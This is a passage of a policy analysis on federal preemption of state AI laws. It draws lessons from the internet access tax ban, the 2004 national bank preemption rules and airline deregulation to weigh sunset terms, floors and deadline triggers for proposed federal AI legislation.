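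Proposals on airline passengers usually depend on the bills that renew the FAA's programs every few years, because Congress has to pass those. The House version of the 2018 bill would have extended preemption by stopping states from requiring additional meal and rest breaks for truck drivers. The final act left this out, but that December the Transportation Department's trucking safety agency used an older safety statute to declare that federal law preempted California's break rules for many drivers. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2021.

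The 2018 act did not change the airline clause, but it created a consumer advocate within the Department. The 2024 act left out Senator Markey's proposal on attorneys general but strengthened federal refund rules and raised the maximum penalty. These improvements probably made it harder to argue for restoring state power. The 2024 act authorizes the FAA's programs through September 2028, so the next regular opportunity to amend the clause is almost two years away.

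### The ban on internet access taxes

In October 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states and cities for three years from taxing internet access or taxing online sales more heavily than other sales. They could still collect ordinary sales tax. The act did not replace the taxes it stopped with a federal tax or any other rule. It set up a commission to study internet taxation, but the members could not reach the two-thirds majority needed for formal recommendations.

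Congress renewed the ban repeatedly before making it permanent.

| Signed | Ban lasted until | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | October 2001 | States that already taxed access could continue |
| November 2001 | November 2003 | None |
| December 2004 | November 2007 | Covered the phone lines used for broadband |
| October 2007 | November 2014 | Excluded television and phone service sold with access |
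| 2014 and 2015 | Several short extensions | None |
| February 2016 | No end date | Older state taxes had to end by July 2020 |

The deadlines gave Congress a reason to fix the wording. Under the 1998 definition, some states taxed broadband delivered over phone lines but not over television cables. Congress removed the difference in 2004. The broader definition might have let a company sell television or phone service together with internet access and claim the tax exemption for all of it, so Congress narrowed the definition in 2007. Congress has made no comparable revision to the word "service" in the airline law, and federal courts still disagree about what it means.

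Other senators, who wanted states to be able to collect sales tax from out-of-state online retailers, also used the recurring renewal deadlines to bargain. They stopped opposing a permanent ban in 2016 after the majority leader promised them a vote on their own bill that year. The vote never took place, and without another deadline they could not use the ban to demand one.

Congress renewed its three-year ban on internet access taxes for more than seventeen years and then removed the end date, so a temporary ban can become permanent. That may have been the right result, since these taxes are unpopular and a ban on them is easy to understand. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) rejects the comparison with the 2025 AI moratorium because the tax law covered one well-defined activity. Bullock, who objects to the airline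 comparison on similar grounds, accepts the tax ban as a sensible choice.

The table does weaken the argument that sunsets force Congress to reconsider a law. The 2004 and 2007 renewals changed the law, but Congress passed the short extensions of 2014 and 2015 in spending bills and changed only the expiration date. It could keep extending a ban on state AI laws in the same way.

### Bank lending before and after the 2004 rules

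The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (the Comptroller), part of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. From 1999 onward North Carolina and other states passed laws against predatory mortgages, such as loans with very high fees or payments the borrower could not afford. In January 2004 the Comptroller issued rules freeing national banks from state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their lending. The rules included a weaker federal substitute, which barred banks from lending mainly on the value of the home without considering whether the borrower could repay.

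Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White studied how the 2004 rules affected mortgage defaults. The rules covered national banks, but mortgage companies with only a state license still had to follow state law. The rules also made little difference in states that had no predatory-lending law to displace. The researchers could therefore compare loans from the two kinds of lender, before and after 2004, in states with and without such laws. They reported in 2012 that, in the states whose laws the rules had displaced, the risk of default on national banks' loans rose by more than they would have expected from the comparison.

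This is better evidence about preemption than the studies of air fares, which measured the effects of ending federal price control. But the study covered years when lenders everywhere were relaxing their standards. Its comparison accounts for changes that affected all lenders, but not for a separate change that affected national banks in the stricter states. Banks could also choose their regulator. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC moved their main US banks to national charters in 2004, so the group of lenders covered by the rules was changing.

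The finding also does not show that preemption was the main cause of the foreclosure crisis. Most subprime loans, the high-cost mortgages at the center of the crisis, came from lenders other than national banks, and states could still regulate many of those lenders.

Congress partly reversed the rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, six and a half years after the Comptroller issued them. A national bank can now ignore a state consumer finance law if the law discriminates against national banks, if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" the bank's powers, or if another federal statute preempts it. The Comptroller must decide case by case whether a state law is preempted, and must review each finding of preemption at least every five years, after asking for public comments. The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. State attorneys general can enforce the Bureau's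 rules against national banks, and those rules generally don't preempt state laws that give consumers more protection.

The Comptroller conceded little in its revised rules of 2011, which dropped the "obstruct, impair, or condition" wording but kept most of the list of state laws that it considered preempted. The list included laws on escrow accounts, in which banks hold homeowners' money for taxes and insurance. New York requires banks to pay at least 2% interest on these accounts. Bank of America paid none, and homeowners sued.

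In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the appeals court had used the wrong test when it ruled for the bank. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges must compare the state law with those in the Court's earlier banking cases and ask how much it interferes in practice. The justices sent the case back without applying the test themselves. So twenty years after the Comptroller's rules, and fourteen after Congress had narrowed them, borrowers and banks still did not know whether New York's 2% rule applied.

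Banking also offers a warning about preemption by agencies, because the Comptroller displaced state laws under a statute from the 1860s that does not mention predatory mortgages. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI. Under that statement, a state law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no authority to preempt state law.

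A policy statement does not bind courts, but it could discourage a state from enforcing its law. An AI statute could prevent much of this by barring agencies from displacing state laws that the statute does not name. Copying the five-year review from Dodd-Frank would help less, because the agency would be reviewing its own decisions.

### Ten, five or three years

The moratorium would have preempted state AI laws for ten years, a term briefly cut to five, and the June 2026 draft would have done so for three. In July the narrower FRONTIER Act replaced that draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the act's preemption but gives no end date, so the states seem likely to lose less power than under the June draft, but for longer.

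A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is far too long for a technology that changes this quickly. Alvarez points out that ten years before the 2025 moratorium, neither large language models nor the transformer, the design behind them, existed. If Congress had frozen state law then, it would have been making decisions about products it could not imagine. Alvarez considers even five years dangerous without basic federal protections.

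A short term helps mainly because it changes who has to persuade Congress. Companies must win a new vote to keep a clause that expires, while states must win one to end a clause that has no end date. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and many subjects never get that many, so the side that doesn't need a new vote has the advantage. State legislators would also have a reason to keep studying AI and drafting bills if they expected to regain their power within a few years.

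The argument against even a short ban on state laws is that it removes the pressure on Congress to legislate. Companies accept federal rules partly because they fear state ones, so Congress has less to offer them in return once it has already blocked the state rules. Alvarez gives an example from the 1990s, when courts disagreed about whether websites were liable for what their users posted. That disagreement helped push Congress to pass a national rule, Section 230.

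A ban also stops states from producing the evidence Congress would need when the ban ends. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, states have tried a variety of approaches to AI. The strictest failed to become law, while modest ones resembling what companies already did succeeded. Congress used the results in the June 2026 draft, which borrowed from California's SB 53. California enacted that law less than three months after the Senate struck out the moratorium, and might never have done so if the moratorium had passed.

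This objection is decisive against a ban without federal rules, whatever its length. It is weaker against a bill like the June draft, because Congress would already have passed rules and would mainly need a reason to update them. Bullock doubts that it would update them. The draft's three years would have blocked laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. Since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, he fears that the country would be left indefinitely with rules designed for the models of 2026. The history of the tax ban supports him, because its first term was also three years.

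### Designing the end date

A sunset works better if only the preemption expires. If the federal duties expired too, developers might for a time have neither federal nor state rules to follow. Renewal of useful laws does sometimes stall. The June draft would have extended a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Roll Call reported that political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay that law's long-term renewal.

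Funding raises the same problem. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the June draft provided annual funding for the federal AI center only from 2027 to 2029, roughly the period when it would have blocked state laws. The funding would have come up for renewal around the time states regained their power, so companies could have offered to support it in return for another term of preemption.

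Congress also has to decide when the preemption term starts. Large developers would have a year to meet the July bill's main duties, so a three-year term starting at the president's signature would leave about two years of experience with the federal rules, and the two-year term that Bullock prefers would leave only one. If the preemption and its term both started on the day the federal duties begin, Congress would have evidence from the full term when it voted on renewal.

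Congress could also leave existing state laws alone and block only new ones. The 1998 ban on internet access taxes did this, and seven states were still collecting such taxes under the exception when Congress made the ban permanent. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a similar choice about cars. California had limited vehicle emissions before Congress overrode state rules in 1967, so Congress allowed California alone to apply for a waiver. The industry found it could accept two standards, but not more. More than a dozen states later adopted California's rules.

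The same approach to AI would let California, New York and Illinois keep their frontier laws while Congress compared them with the federal rules. The word "new" in the July FRONTIER Act might have this effect by accident. A weakness of the car example is that California needs federal permission for its stricter rules and can lose it when the government in Washington changes. Congress would protect the three AI laws better by naming them in the statute than by making the states apply for a waiver.

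### A floor, or a deadline for the federal government

If federal law sets only a floor, the end date matters much less because states can respond to a weak federal rule at any time. But according to Broadband Breakfast's description of Trahan's November summary, only state laws more protective than the bill would stand, so someone would have to decide which laws qualify.

It can be hard to tell which of two laws is stricter. New York requires an incident report within 72 hours but does not count the theft of a model if nobody is hurt. A federal rule that counted such thefts but allowed 15 days to report would be stricter about what must be reported and looser about when. Judges comparing the two laws as a whole could find either one stricter. Comparing them one duty at a time would be simpler. A developer would report every incident that either law covers and meet the shorter deadline when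 both apply. The statute could say that a state duty survives whenever a company can comply with both it and federal law.

If Republicans refuse a floor, a compromise would be a ceiling that applies only while the federal government does its job. Congress did this in 2016 when it rewrote the law on toxic chemicals. While the Environmental Protection Agency evaluates the risks of a chemical it has given high priority, states generally cannot impose new restrictions on it. If the agency misses its deadline for finishing the evaluation, states can act again.

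The 180-day deadlines for the Under Secretary's rules in the July FRONTIER Act could serve the same purpose, but the summary of the bill includes no provision that restores state power if the Under Secretary is late. Congress could let states enforce their own laws on any subject where the federal rule is overdue, until that rule takes effect.

Companies would dislike the uncertainty, because a state law could come back into force at short notice. But they would also have a strong reason to press the agency to finish its work, whereas under an unconditional ceiling a late rule does them no harm. The trigger would not help if the agency issued a weak rule on time, so Congress would still need a floor or an end date.

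If the 1978 Act had preempted state laws only once federal rules on the same subject took effect, New York could have kept its law on stranded planes until the federal three-hour limit began in April 2010.
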